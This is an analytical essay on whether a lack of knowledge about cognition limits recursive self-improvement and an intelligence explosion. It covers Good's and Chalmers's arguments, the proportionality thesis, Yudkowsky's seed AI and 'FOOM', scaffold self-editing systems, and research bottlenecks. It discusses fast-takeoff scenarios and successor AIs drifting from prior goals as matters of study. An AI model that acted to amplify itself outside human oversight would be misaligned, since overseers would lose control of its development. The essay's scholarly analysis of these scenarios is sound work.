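# Knowledge of cognition as a limit on recursive self-improvement in AI

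## What recursive self-improvement means and what there is to know about a mind

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, and each gain also increases the ability to make the next. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, and that machine intelligence would then rise rapidly to far above the human level, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". For decades, mostly philosophers and futurists discussed the subject. It is now partly company practice. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into its codebase.

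AI systems can already write much of the code for building AI systems, but the ability to rewrite its own program may not be enough for an AI to become more intelligent. Someone with access to every line of a chess program may not know which line to change to make it play better, and an AI with access to its own program could be in the same position. Sceptics of the intelligence explosion think it would be, because nobody has a good account of what makes a mind intelligent. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what counts as the AI's "own program" and what sort of knowledge they mean by an "account".

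### The parts of an AI system

A traditional chess program is ordinary code that a programmer can read from top to bottom. A language model is instead produced by training code, a fairly short and readable program that uses a large body of text to produce a neural network. The network consists of weights, typically billions of numbers, which the training code repeatedly adjusts so that the network predicts the text a little better each time. These weights determine what the network does, and no programmer chose any of them. The trained network usually runs inside a scaffold, which many papers call a harness. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improvement methods, lists the scaffold's parts as tools, the instructions and other text given to the model, a memory, stored "skills", and the code that coordinates them.

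An AI could change any of these, and the work involved is quite different in each case.

Training code is easy to edit, but finding out whether an edit helped is slow, because the code has its effect only through the network it produces. A training run can take three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). Developers shorten the wait by trying ideas on small networks first, but this can lead them to discard useful algorithms. Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* knew of some that work at large scale but fail at small scale.

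Weights can change in two ways. The usual way is more training, in which someone picks the data or the reward and the training procedure finds the new weights. In SEAL, a system Zhou and colleagues describe, the language model makes that choice. It writes training material or instructions for an update, the system trains the model on them, and the updated model's score on a task becomes the reward for learning to write better updates. SEAL does this without inspecting any weights. The other way is to set particular weights directly, which makes sense only for someone who knows what those weights do.

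The scaffold comes closest to the old picture of a program rewriting itself. An agent (a model running in a loop with tools) can read its scaffold, edit it and run the new version the same afternoon. The Darwin Gödel Machine, another system in the survey, edits the program of a coding agent, tests the result and keeps an archive of versions to branch from. A later system, Hyperagents, can also change the part that proposes the changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the same field, places rewriting a whole scaffold closer to recursive self-improvement than any other method it covers.

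Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, compare a model's weights to a craftsman's hands and its scaffold to the workshop. A sharper tool lets the same hands do more, but rearranging the workshop does not make the hands more skilful. By this analogy, rewriting the scaffold can make new improvements possible for a while, up to a ceiling set by the weights. The paper assumes both that scaffold changes extend what an agent can do and that the weights impose a ceiling. It proposes testing the first assumption by holding the model fixed, adding tools one at a time and measuring the effect, but it does not run this experiment or estimate the ceiling for any given model.

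An AI can most easily read and rewrite its training code and scaffold, but most of what makes it intelligent is in its weights, which nobody can read the way they read code. Much of the dispute about recursive self-improvement comes from this mismatch.

### When self-improvement is recursive

Zhou and colleagues write one round of self-improvement as a function. Let A<sub>t</sub> be the whole system, model and scaffold, at round t. Then, slightly simplified,

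A<sub>t+1</sub> = R(A<sub>t</sub>, F(P(A<sub>t</sub>)))

Here P proposes a changed version, F tests it and attaches the result, and R decides whether to keep the change. F contains the evaluator, which is the test, benchmark or judge that decides what counts as an improvement. Without an evaluator, the system cannot tell which changes are improvements. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-improvement as a system taking part in producing a better version of itself or its outputs, where "better" means better according to some evaluator.

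Zhou and colleagues call the process recursive if the system modifies itself, keeps the changes, and uses the revised system both for later tasks and for later modifications. This test is loose: an agent that saves a note about spreadsheets and can consult it when writing the next one would pass, even if the second note is no better than the first.

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, uses a stricter definition. He says a system produces positive "recursive gain" when it helps create a successor that is better at making improvements, meaning that the successor can make a further improvement of similar size with less work, or a larger one with the same resources and information. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue along a sequence of systems. Suppose a model writes medical training material for itself and becomes better at diagnosing illnesses. This is self-improvement,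 but it does not lead to more, because better diagnosis does not help the model build better models. If the material instead made the model better at spotting flaws in machine-learning experiments, the next round of improvement might go better than the last. The stricter definition is useful here because the argument for an intelligence explosion depends on each gain helping to produce the next.

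Fast progress is therefore weaker evidence of self-improvement than it seems. Sunehag points out that AI development can speed up in calendar time even while each comparable improvement takes more work than the one before, because more agents, chips and accumulated code go into it. He cites the software platform GitHub, which counted 7.38 billion commits (saved changes to code) in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. This increase shows that more work is being done, but it is little evidence that the systems have become better at improving systems.

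Chen and colleagues draw a different main distinction. Bounded self-refinement, as they call it, improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, while in the open-ended kind the system also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement. Nearly all the papers they surveyed study the bounded kind, so in most published work people rather than the systems decide what counts as better. This does not prove that nothing recursive is going on, since a bounded loop could still pass Sunehag's test for some time if its fixed evaluator happened to measure skill at AI research.

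Recursive self-improvement does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates several claims that are often made together: that AI contributes to AI research, that it can do the research without people, and that progress then speeds up even if outside inputs such as human labour and computing power do not grow. The last claim could be false even if AI research were fully automated, because improvements may become harder to find faster than the systems become better at finding them.

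### Editing oneself and building a successor

The word "self" is also ambiguous. An AI might inspect and change the processes that produce its own thinking (direct self-editing), or it might do the research and engineering that produce another, better AI (successor building). People use "recursive self-improvement" for both, and Simon Lermen, who writes on AI risk, has objected to this.

Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, traces the phrase to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2008 described an AI rewriting the cognitive algorithm it runs on ("rewriting your own source code in RAM"). Present AI systems have no special insight into their own workings. Lermen expects that when they do AI research, they will mostly select data, tune settings and improve training environments, much as human researchers do. He gives the example of an AI that realises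 its working memory is too small for research. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI enlarges its memory directly. Today's AI would face "a black box of itself", so noticing the problem would not reveal how to fix it.

Lermen thinks an AI that understands its own workings gets fast feedback and very likely a fast takeoff. It may also understand how its preferences are encoded, which would help it keep them as it changes itself. An AI that builds successors without this understanding works more slowly, and each generation may drift further from the goals of the last. Lermen still expects automated research to speed up AI development substantially, but he denies that Yudkowsky's conclusion about speed carries over unchanged.

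A commenter on Lermen's essay proposed names for the two cases. In "introspective" recursive self-improvement, an AI observes and modifies its own cognition while it is thinking. In the "extrospective" kind, AIs take over the workflow of human researchers (reading papers, forming hypotheses, running experiments), and the mind that does the research need not be the one that gets improved. The commenter expected the distinction to blur, because AIs trained to study the insides of neural networks might one day study and adjust their own. Lermen thinks direct self-editing will probably come eventually, perhaps after automated researchers find successor designs that are easier to understand.

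The LessWrong post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes an "easy" form from a "hard" one. In the easy form, AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs. In the hard form, an AI changes itself in some way beyond updating its weights, while keeping exactly the same memories and goals. The example given of the hard form, which the post describes as completely unrealistic, is a language model that swaps one type of internal component for another without ruining itself. Commenters doubted that the distinction is so sharp. One asked how a new version of oneself differs from a successor, and was told that GPT-5 training GPT-6 from scratch would be the easy form, while GPT-5 turning into something else without losing what its weights hold would be the hard form. Another suggested a "medium" case, in which an AI adds new, empty parameters to a network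 and lets training fill them in.

These pairs are similar but not identical, because "introspective" refers to where the observing happens and "hard" to what survives the change. An AI that read its own weights and corrected a few of them would count as "introspective" but, by the letter of the LessWrong post, would not count as "hard". SEAL changes its own weights without seeing into them, so it modifies itself but falls short of direct self-editing. Whether an AI sees into its own weights matters most for the question of what it must know.

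Lermen's claim about the original meaning can be checked against *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), which collects definitions from Good in 1965 to a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, published by Anthropic. Good wrote of machines designing better machines, so successor building is the older idea. But the phrase "recursive self-improvement" was popularised, and may well have been coined, by Yudkowsky, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In a 2007 definition that they quote, he linked it to "seed AI", an AI designed for self-understanding as well as self-modification. The same year, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro defined a self-improving AI as one that understands its own behaviour and can change itself. Favaro and Clark's definition no longer includes self-understanding. They define the term as an AI system fully autonomously designing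 and developing its own successor.

By 2026 the systems that people wanted to describe were doing a lot of AI research with little insight into themselves. An argument from 2007 and a forecast from 2026 may therefore share the term "recursive self-improvement" but differ on whether the AI has to understand anything about itself. Usage varies even within 2026. In his newsletter, Clark distinguished a "maximalist" version, where an AI designs its successor on its own, from a "prosaic" one, where the AI companies become steadily more productive. In a research note from METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, staff members Cunningham and Parker Whitfill report that some people apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research, some only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and others only to full autonomy. In the economics paper, which Whitfill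 also co-wrote, they chose not to use the term in a technical sense.

### Three kinds of knowledge

"Understanding intelligence" covers at least three different kinds of knowledge, and a system can have one without the others.

Engineering knowledge is knowing which changes to the data, the training or the scaffold improve results, without knowing why. The standard example from language models is the scaling law. Researchers trained many models of different sizes, recorded how well each predicted text, and fitted a curve relating the computing power and data used in training to the size of the error. With the curve, a company can estimate how well a large model will predict text before paying to train it, but the curve doesn't explain how a network predicts text. This sort of knowledge has brought large improvements. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training needed to match the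 text prediction of GPT-2, a model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about two and a half times a year. They also write that the science of AI capabilities "is in its infancy".

Mechanistic knowledge is knowing how the parts of a particular system produce its thinking. Researchers at Anthropic have described a component of language models called the induction head. When a word appears for the second time in a text, this component finds the earlier occurrence and makes whatever followed it there more likely to come next. Someone who knows this about a model can say which part does this job and what would go wrong if it were removed. The AI in Lermen's example lacks this kind of knowledge. It can tell from its failures that its memory is too small, but it does not know which parts set the limit.

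A theory of cognition would consist of general principles that explain what makes any system intelligent and predict what would make it more so. With such a theory, we could predict before training a language model whether a redesign would improve its reasoning, by how much, and whether the same would hold for another type of network. Only fragments of such a theory exist. For example, extra layers have been found to improve a network's reasoning over several steps in some cases. Sunehag's explanation is that each further layer is another stage at which the network can combine relationships it picked up earlier. This explanation is fairly general, but it does not predict the size of the effect or when more layers stop helping. His wider proposal is to measure intelligence by what he calls grasp, which is how well a system performs for a given amount of work when the information it receives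 is held fixed. This measure clarifies what "more intelligent" could mean, but it does not provide a design for a more intelligent system.

Direct self-editing requires mechanistic knowledge, since an AI that alters its own workings without knowing what they do is guessing. Building a successor can rely on engineering knowledge for a while at least, as AI companies have done so far. The hard question is how far that knowledge can take them. In the discussion of Lermen's essay, a commenter pointed out that recent gains came from computing power, human research and experiments, and that looking inside models and modifying them directly has so far produced little. Another participant argued that this could change because AI is good at simple, repetitive work, so if networks became readable enough, an AI could go through millions of tiny circuits and adjust each one. Neither offered data, and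 the second argument depends on a level of readability that nobody has yet achieved.

### Binding constraints

Knowledge limits self-improvement if it is the binding constraint, meaning that a shortage of it sets the pace and adding more of the other inputs helps little. Knowledge could be useful without limiting self-improvement in this sense.

Coding is a good example because AI has taken over more of it than of any other part of AI research. Suppose a research cycle takes 100 hours, with 30 spent writing code and 70 spent thinking of ideas, waiting for experiments and making sense of the results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, it takes 3 hours instead of 30, so the cycle takes 73 hours and runs about 1.37 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the speed-up would only rise to about 1.43, because the other 70 hours would remain. If AI instead made those 70 hours of work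 ten times faster and the coding still took 30 hours, the cycle would take 37 hours and run 2.7 times as fast.

The general rule is called Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who stated it in 1967. If a part takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. However large s gets, this overall speedup never exceeds 1/(1 − p). *Amdahl's law and agentic coding*, by the blogger evnm, gives a cooking example in which buying ready-cut vegetables reduces the preparation from fifteen minutes to one, but the roasting still takes forty-five.

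Amdahl's law assumes that the cycle keeps using the same amount of every input. But when code becomes easier to produce, people write more of it, try experiments that used to take too much effort, and use the time they save for other work. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much this changes research output. He guesses that AI researchers used to spend about half their time on code. If everything else were a strict bottleneck, their output could at most double. Anthropic reported eight times as much merged code per contributor, which on his model could not happen if code were useless without a matching amount of everything else. Using a standard economic formula in which plentiful code can partly make up for the scarcity of other inputs, he gets about 2.8 times the research output per person. In the earlier example, where coding is 30% of the work and becomes ten times faster,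 the same formula gives a gain of about 2, compared with 1.37 under Amdahl's law.

Kwa gives these estimates as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. AI may also write more lines for the same job, or a lot of code that hardly matters, and either would lower the estimates. I would not rely on the 2.8 figure. His exercise does show that a scarce input need not be a strict limit, and that how limiting it is depends on how well the plentiful inputs can substitute for it. Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds a model on much the same quantities: the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

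Looking at where the time goes can also suggest the wrong constraint. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) timed AI agents that carried out research projects and wrote them up, and found that running experiments took 67 to 83% of the total time. But when the researchers had one of the agents repeat the projects that use graphics chips, on more powerful hardware and with a matched budget, its papers scored slightly lower on average. A shortage of knowledge would look much the same from outside. Code and chips would become plentiful and experiments would finish sooner, but the results would be no better, because no human or machine would know which experiments were worth running.

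## The argument that AI design leads to better AI design

In 1965, Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine.

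Much of this follows from Good's definition, under which a machine that was bad at designing machines would not be ultraintelligent. If designing a mind takes a theory of cognition, his machine is by definition better than any person at working one out. An AI that beat everyone at mathematics, law and chess but was a mediocre AI researcher would not meet the definition, and neither would an AI about as capable as an ordinary person. The argument assumes that an ultraintelligent machine already exists, so it does not establish whether the first AI of roughly human level would be one or could turn itself into one.

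Good also wrote that the machine could design "even better machines" but did not explain what they would be better than. The philosopher David Chalmers supplies the missing step in *The Singularity* (2010). A machine that is better at design than people can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. People designed the first machine, so it can design one more intelligent than itself. This argument requires "design" to include whatever people did to produce the first machine. Today that is mostly training neural networks, so the machine would also have to be better than people at training them.

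The same form of argument can go wrong in other subjects. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers repeats a parody that he heard from a teacher at a discussion in Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers suggests that this might fail because ordinary training may never produce a superteacher, because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, or because the human brain has limits. The last problem may not apply to AI, since developers can enlarge a network, which a teacher can't do to a pupil's brain. The other two do apply, so the argument for AI requires that the first machine can be built and that a better designer produces a correspondingly better designer.

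### From human level to beyond it

Chalmers set the argument out as a list of premises, so that anyone who rejected it would have to say which premise was false. By "AI" he means artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

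1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" can mean within centuries and "soon after" within decades, so the argument does not depend on a forecast for the next few years. Each premise is also qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of energy or a decision to stop.

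Ignorance is not a defeater in this sense. A research team that doesn't know how to build a better AI lacks the capacity to do so; no outside event is stopping it. So if missing knowledge stops the chain, one of the premises is false. Chalmers admits that the line between lacking a capacity and lacking the circumstances to use it is blurry, and that a shortage of resources could count as either.

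Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that people will be able to copy a human brain in software, and that evolution produced human intelligence without a designer. Copying a brain requires detailed knowledge of neurons and their connections, but not a theory of what makes the whole intelligent, and evolution required no knowledge at all. So his defense of the premise assumes little knowledge of cognition. In 2010, however, he thought the biggest bottleneck was software, not hardware, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

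The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making AI that people can easily improve to make more intelligent AI. Human reproduction makes human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because improving the act of conception does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain has a similar problem, since beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Chalmers expects programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, because developers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm and can run the process for longer.

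If AI comes from an extendible method, then by definition people can extend the method and get more intelligent AI. The argument still has to show that the method will be extendible, and that premise assumes some knowledge. People can't "easily" improve a method unless they know which changes help or can find out with little effort. Developers of language models have had a fair amount of this engineering knowledge. Scaling laws, for instance, let them extend the method without a theory of cognition.

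It is harder to judge how extendible a method has to be. In his reply, Chalmers writes that a small, finite amount of extendibility is enough to get from AI to AI+. But his AI may be only as intelligent as an average person, while AI+ has to be more intelligent than everyone. Improvements to a method could get that far, as they did in chess programs, or could stop short of AI+.

In the second premise, people extend the method used to build AI. Only the third premise requires an AI to design AI, and by then the AI is already more intelligent than any human. An AI of average human ability might be useless as an AI researcher, but that is a problem only for those who expect the explosion to start as soon as AI reaches human level, not for Chalmers.

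### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers supports the third premise with a sequence of AI systems. AI<sub>0</sub> creates the first AI+, which is AI<sub>1</sub>, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. If every system can create another that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, the sequence eventually reaches AI++. To show that each system can do this, Chalmers assumes that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

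He also gives a more exact version that does not mention intelligence. Take some ability that differs between systems, and let G(x) be how much of it a system x has. Let G′(x) be the highest level of G that x can give to a system it creates. The ability is "self-amplifying", starting from people, if two conditions hold. First, people can create a system with more of it than they have, so that G′ is greater than G for people. Second, for any two systems a and b in the line that follows, if G(a) is greater than G(b), then

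G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b)

Suppose people have 100 units of the ability and can create a system with 110. The new system has 10% more than people, so by the second condition the best system it can create must have at least 10% more than the best people can create, or at least 121 units. That system can create one with 133.1, and so on. The level doubles roughly every seven steps.

Suppose that the system with 110 units can only create one with 115.5. It has 10% more of the ability than people have, but its best creation is only 5% better than theirs, so the second condition fails. If each later gain is half the one before (2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on), the level never rises more than about 21% above the starting level.

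| Step | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 7 | 194.9 | 121.2 |
| 14 | 379.7 | 121.4 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 |

The two sequences are the same after one step and differ by about 5% after two, so someone who saw an AI make its first successful improvement to AI could not tell from that alone which sequence had begun. In one intermediate case, the gain at each step is 10% divided by the step number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on). The level then rises without limit, but takes more than 600 steps to double.

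The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if it works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as the logarithm. A system whose score goes from 100 to 200 to 300 makes equal gains on the original scale but shrinking gains on the logarithmic one. He therefore limits the argument to measures that match ordinary judgements about who is more intelligent. These judgements work passably for people and mice but are little help in deciding whether one research system is 5% or 10% more intelligent than another.

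The thesis only has to hold within one family of designs, for as many steps as it takes to produce systems far more capable than people. If that means a hundredfold increase, it would take 49 steps with a gain of 10% each.

Even in this weaker form the thesis needs support, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad remarks that Chalmers supports it only briefly. Chalmers expects a 10% increase in intelligence to bring all sorts of breakthroughs, so that the next increase would be well over 10%. He also compares Alan Turing with an average human. The difference in their design capacity seems relatively small to him, but it led to a large difference in what they designed, which was a computer in Turing's case and nothing of importance in the other.

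The Turing example also supports a slightly different claim from the one he needs. It links a difference in design capacity to a difference in the machines designed, but the thesis starts from a difference in intelligence, and the doubtful step is whether more intelligence brings more design capacity. The difference between Turing and an average person is also not obviously small, since it is huge if we judge it by what they could design.

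The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. Chalmers answered in 2012 that his definitions exclude such a series, because each system has to be better than the last by at least δ. That is logically correct, but it doesn't resolve the practical worry. If gains shrink, at some point no system can create a successor that is better by δ, and the sequence ends. Chalmers accepts that a critic can question the premise in this way. He also wrote that his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the symposium's 26 articles had focused on it.

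McDermott also doubted that any method can be extended without limit. Chalmers agrees that a single method probably won't lead all the way to AI++, but expects more intelligent systems to find new methods. He distinguishes "hill-climbing", in which a designer improves a system by small steps, from "hill-leaping", in which the designer sees a promising kind of design far from the current one and goes straight to it. Small steps can end at a design that no small change would improve, but a leap could still reach a better one.

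Hill-leaping depends on knowledge of cognition, though Chalmers does not put it that way. A designer taking small steps can try each change and keep the ones that improve performance. A designer who leaps to a very different system must either know before building it that it will be better, or build many such systems and hope that one is. Knowing in advance takes something close to a theory of cognition. If more intelligent systems are good at developing such a theory, hill-leaping could keep the gains from shrinking. If they are not, Chalmers loses one of his main replies to the worry about diminishing returns.

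Chalmers has a fallback argument based on speed. An AI only somewhat more intelligent than people might still think much faster, and he imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project took five years to do. Faster AIs could also develop faster computers sooner. If AIs take two years of their own time to double computing speed, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the infinite series is over within four years. Chalmers accepts that physical limits would stop this well short of infinity.

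Conscious Entities' *It's not Intelligence* (2016), a post on a philosophy blog, questions whether humanlike thinking would get any faster on a faster computer, since nobody understands neurons well enough to say how fast they are at what they do. Even if it would, a faster researcher would still have to wait months for training runs, and would run through its good ideas sooner. Speed lets a designer use its knowledge faster, but helps it gain new knowledge only to the extent that this comes from thinking.

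One can believe in AI+ and remain undecided about the rest of the argument. *The Singularity* (2012), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions that breaks the subject into separate theses, puts the chance of AI+ at about 0.75. It calls Good's and Chalmers's case for an explosion plausible but declines to give it a probability, because the case depends on self-amplifying abilities and on the absence of limits to intelligence and resources.

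### Whether intelligence brings the ability to design AI

Most people have human-level intelligence and cannot design an AI, so human-level intelligence is not enough by itself, though the reason is less clear. Isaac Newton could not have designed a language model because he lacked computers and some three centuries of mathematics and engineering, not because he lacked intelligence. Most brilliant people alive today could not design one either, because they have spent their lives learning other things. The ability to design AI depends on knowledge, tools and colleagues as well as intelligence, and a person can have a great deal of one and very little of the others.

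Developers, however, can train an AI on the whole research literature, and once one copy is a competent AI researcher they can run thousands, so an AI would not be in the position of the average person. Prescott (2013), in *The AI singularity and runaway human intelligence*, argues that comparing advanced AI with average human intelligence is inappropriate. Average people do not build AI, so to speed up the work, an AI has to add something to what a field of specialists with good tools can already do.

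Training on the literature can teach an AI what the field has written down, such as scaling laws, the common training methods and thousands of experimental results, but not a theory of cognition, because the field does not have one. If the next improvement needs knowledge that no human has, the AI must discover it. The question is then whether a more intelligent system would be proportionately better at making such discoveries.

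Conscious Entities is sceptical of this argument. The author doubts that inventiveness is a single capacity, or even a capacity at all, because the inventor also has to be "on the right page". The example given is Darwin and Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently, about twenty years apart. Since nobody had worked it out in the centuries before, the timing suggests that the state of knowledge mattered a lot. But millions of people had access to much the same knowledge and did not have the idea, so the example does not show that ability counts for little. It fits the view that a discovery needs both knowledge and ability, in which case extra intelligence helps less when the knowledge is missing.

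An article on the Indian news site Scroll.in raises the related doubt that recursive self-improvement may begin only above some level of intelligence. If that level is well above the human level, people may not be smart enough to build a machine that reaches it. Chalmers lists this possible obstacle as "failure of takeoff". He replies that his arguments for AI and AI+ give some reason to think people have already reached the takeoff point for certain abilities, such as programming.

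The Scroll.in article accepts that the tipping point is unlikely to be below human level, on the grounds that people could otherwise probably simulate such a machine today and the process would already have started. This seems too quick, since being more intelligent than a machine does not mean knowing how to make it. People were more intelligent than any chess program for thousands of years before they knew how to write one. Chalmers leaves open that a system far below human level could start the process if it happened to be good at improving itself or designing others.

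Measuring intelligence on a single scale makes it look more closely tied to skill at designing AI than it may be. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, warns that excellent results on one type of task, such as an IQ test, do not show that an AI has broad abilities beyond it. An AI could therefore score above every human on some overall measure and still be worse than the best AI researchers at AI research. It would count as AI+ but not as ultraintelligent in Good's sense. An AI could also be superb at AI research and poor at most other things.

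Chalmers can avoid this problem by choosing a narrower ability than intelligence as G, and he suggests programming. He thinks it is reasonable to expect people to build systems that program better than they do, and those systems to build better programmers in turn. The first expectation looks stronger in 2026 than it did in 2010. The second is weaker than it looks, because writing code is only part of making a better AI. Better programming improves the next system a lot only if a lack of good programming was what limited the last one.

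G could instead be the ability to do AI research as a whole, including choosing which experiments are worth running. An increase in that ability would much more plausibly lead to further increases. But G would then include whatever knowledge of cognition good AI research requires, and the first condition would become the hard one to meet, because someone would have to create a system that is better than people at acquiring this knowledge. Chalmers's definition is useful because it shows what must be true of an ability for it to explode, but he gives no evidence that any ability people know how to build meets both conditions.

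Even if one ability explodes, others might not increase with it. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. For example, programming ability could explode while the ability to solve scientific or social problems hardly improved. He considers it an open question how closely such abilities are correlated, but suspects that enough of them are to make an explosion interesting.

### Objections from Prinz, Pigliucci and Aleksander

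In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2012), the philosopher Jesse Prinz claims that Chalmers's argument proves "both too much and too little". It proves too much because, if the reasoning were right, superintelligence would probably exist already. Prinz relies here on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that if superintelligent beings run many simulated worlds, most minds are in simulations, and we are probably among them. In that case, our creators would probably destroy us before we built an AI++ that could threaten them. Prinz adds that we may also destroy ourselves through weapons or damage to the environment.

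Chalmers replies that superintelligent beings would probably run millions of simulations at once without watching them and collect the statistics at the end, so most simulated people would be in no danger from their creators. In any case, he counts a catastrophe as a defeater, and he claims only that AI++ will come if there are no defeaters. This is a fair answer, but the exchange has little bearing on what an AI would have to know, because Prinz's scenario gives reasons why the chain might end early even if intelligent systems are able to design better ones.

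Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher with a background in biology, made objections that come closer. In a 2009 post on his blog, Rationally Speaking, he reported on a talk in which Chalmers presented an early version of the argument. Pigliucci complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ and AI++, gave no positive reasons for his premises and left it to others to disprove them. He thought the phrase "absent defeaters" reduced the argument to saying that something is true unless proven false. He also objected to extrapolating from the growth in computing power, arguing that computing power is not intelligence and that nobody understands the causes of intelligence.

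Chalmers answers several of these points in the paper he published the next year. He defines all three terms, and he limits defeaters to things that stop a system from using a capacity it has. He notes that the conclusion would be nearly trivial if anything that could prevent a singularity counted as a defeater. He also rejects forecasts based on hardware trends. Pigliucci suspected that human intelligence might not be algorithmic in the way computer programs are. Chalmers replies to objections of this kind that an AI need not be an ordinary computer program. Pigliucci's remark that AI had little to show after decades of work no longer holds.

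Pigliucci's complaint that Chalmers gives too few positive reasons still applies to the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers supports only with the Turing example and an expectation about breakthroughs. His complaint about extrapolation is harder to judge. He holds that a trend is a bad guide to the future unless we understand reasonably well what causes it. Scaling laws are a partial counterexample, since developers rely on them without that understanding, but they only cover errors in predicting text. Extrapolating AI's ability to design AI would first require measuring that ability over several generations of AI, and the generations the proportionality thesis describes did not exist when Chalmers wrote.

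Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher who took part in the 2012 symposium, objected that designing a system with more than human intelligence would require complete knowledge of oneself and a complete cognitive psychology. Chalmers doubts that this knowledge is needed. He argues that people could copy a brain "without much theoretical understanding", and that machine learning and artificial evolution may reach intelligence by a route quite different from the human one.

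"Complete" is surely too strong, since developers have greatly improved language models without anything close to a complete psychology of people or of the models. But Chalmers's reply is better at showing how people might reach human-level AI than how anyone would get beyond it. If researchers copy a brain, he expects theoretical understanding to come later, once they can experiment freely on the copy. He also holds that a more accurate copy of a brain would not be more intelligent, so anyone who wanted to make the copy more intelligent would need to find out which changes to make.

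## Being able to change one's code and knowing what to change

An AI could rewrite its own program, which people cannot do with their brains. This is a good reason to expect an AI to improve itself quickly only if lack of access to one's own code or brain is what limits self-improvement.

Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could both access and understand its own code. His "seed AI" need not be very intelligent at first, but its programmers would design it to understand and rewrite its own thinking, so that it could gradually take over their work. Somebody would have written each part of a seed AI for a purpose, which is not true of a language model.

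In December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that such a system would be powerful on Overcoming Bias, a blog where he debated the subject with the economist Robin Hanson. Natural selection produced the human brain, which produced science. Science made people better at discovering things but left the brain much as it was ten thousand years ago. An AI that could rewrite its own cognitive algorithms would also change the source of its discoveries. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, a later discussion page, Yudkowsky concluded that a process able to improve other processes should either "flatline" or "FOOM" (grow explosively) when applied to itself. He thought progress near the human pace was very unlikely, because returns would have to diminish at almost exactly the right rate.

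So by his own account, an AI might rewrite itself without improving. His replies to commenters show what he thought would determine whether it improved.

### What a seed AI would know about its parts

Yudkowsky gave, as one example of a task for a self-improving AI, writing a better algorithm for storing, associating and retrieving memories. Hal Finney, a professional programmer, asked what "better" meant. A new algorithm might be better at storing memories and worse at retrieving them, or give better answers more slowly. The AI might also work on the problem and find no real improvement. Finney doubted that he could significantly improve many standard algorithms himself. He also wondered whether a better memory would lead to further gains or just make the AI faster.

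Yudkowsky replied that a reasonably sophisticated AI would have something like an internal economy. Remembering uses computing time, so the AI must have beliefs about why it is worth that time and which other tasks depend on it. It could measure these benefits in a common unit, how much it expects them to advance its goals. If a new algorithm gave more accurate answers but took twice as long, the AI could work out whether the accuracy was worth the delay. It would not be trying to improve "an inscrutable piece of code that has no known purpose". Yudkowsky conceded that without such insight the AI would find it harder to rewrite itself, and that human programmers would probably dominate its development at that stage.

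His reply answers Finney's question about measurement but not Finney's worry that the AI might find no improvement. An AI that knows what a part is for can judge a new version of it, but may still not know how to invent a better one. Programmers, for example, know exactly what a sorting algorithm is for and can time it to the microsecond, yet few could write one better than the standard ones.

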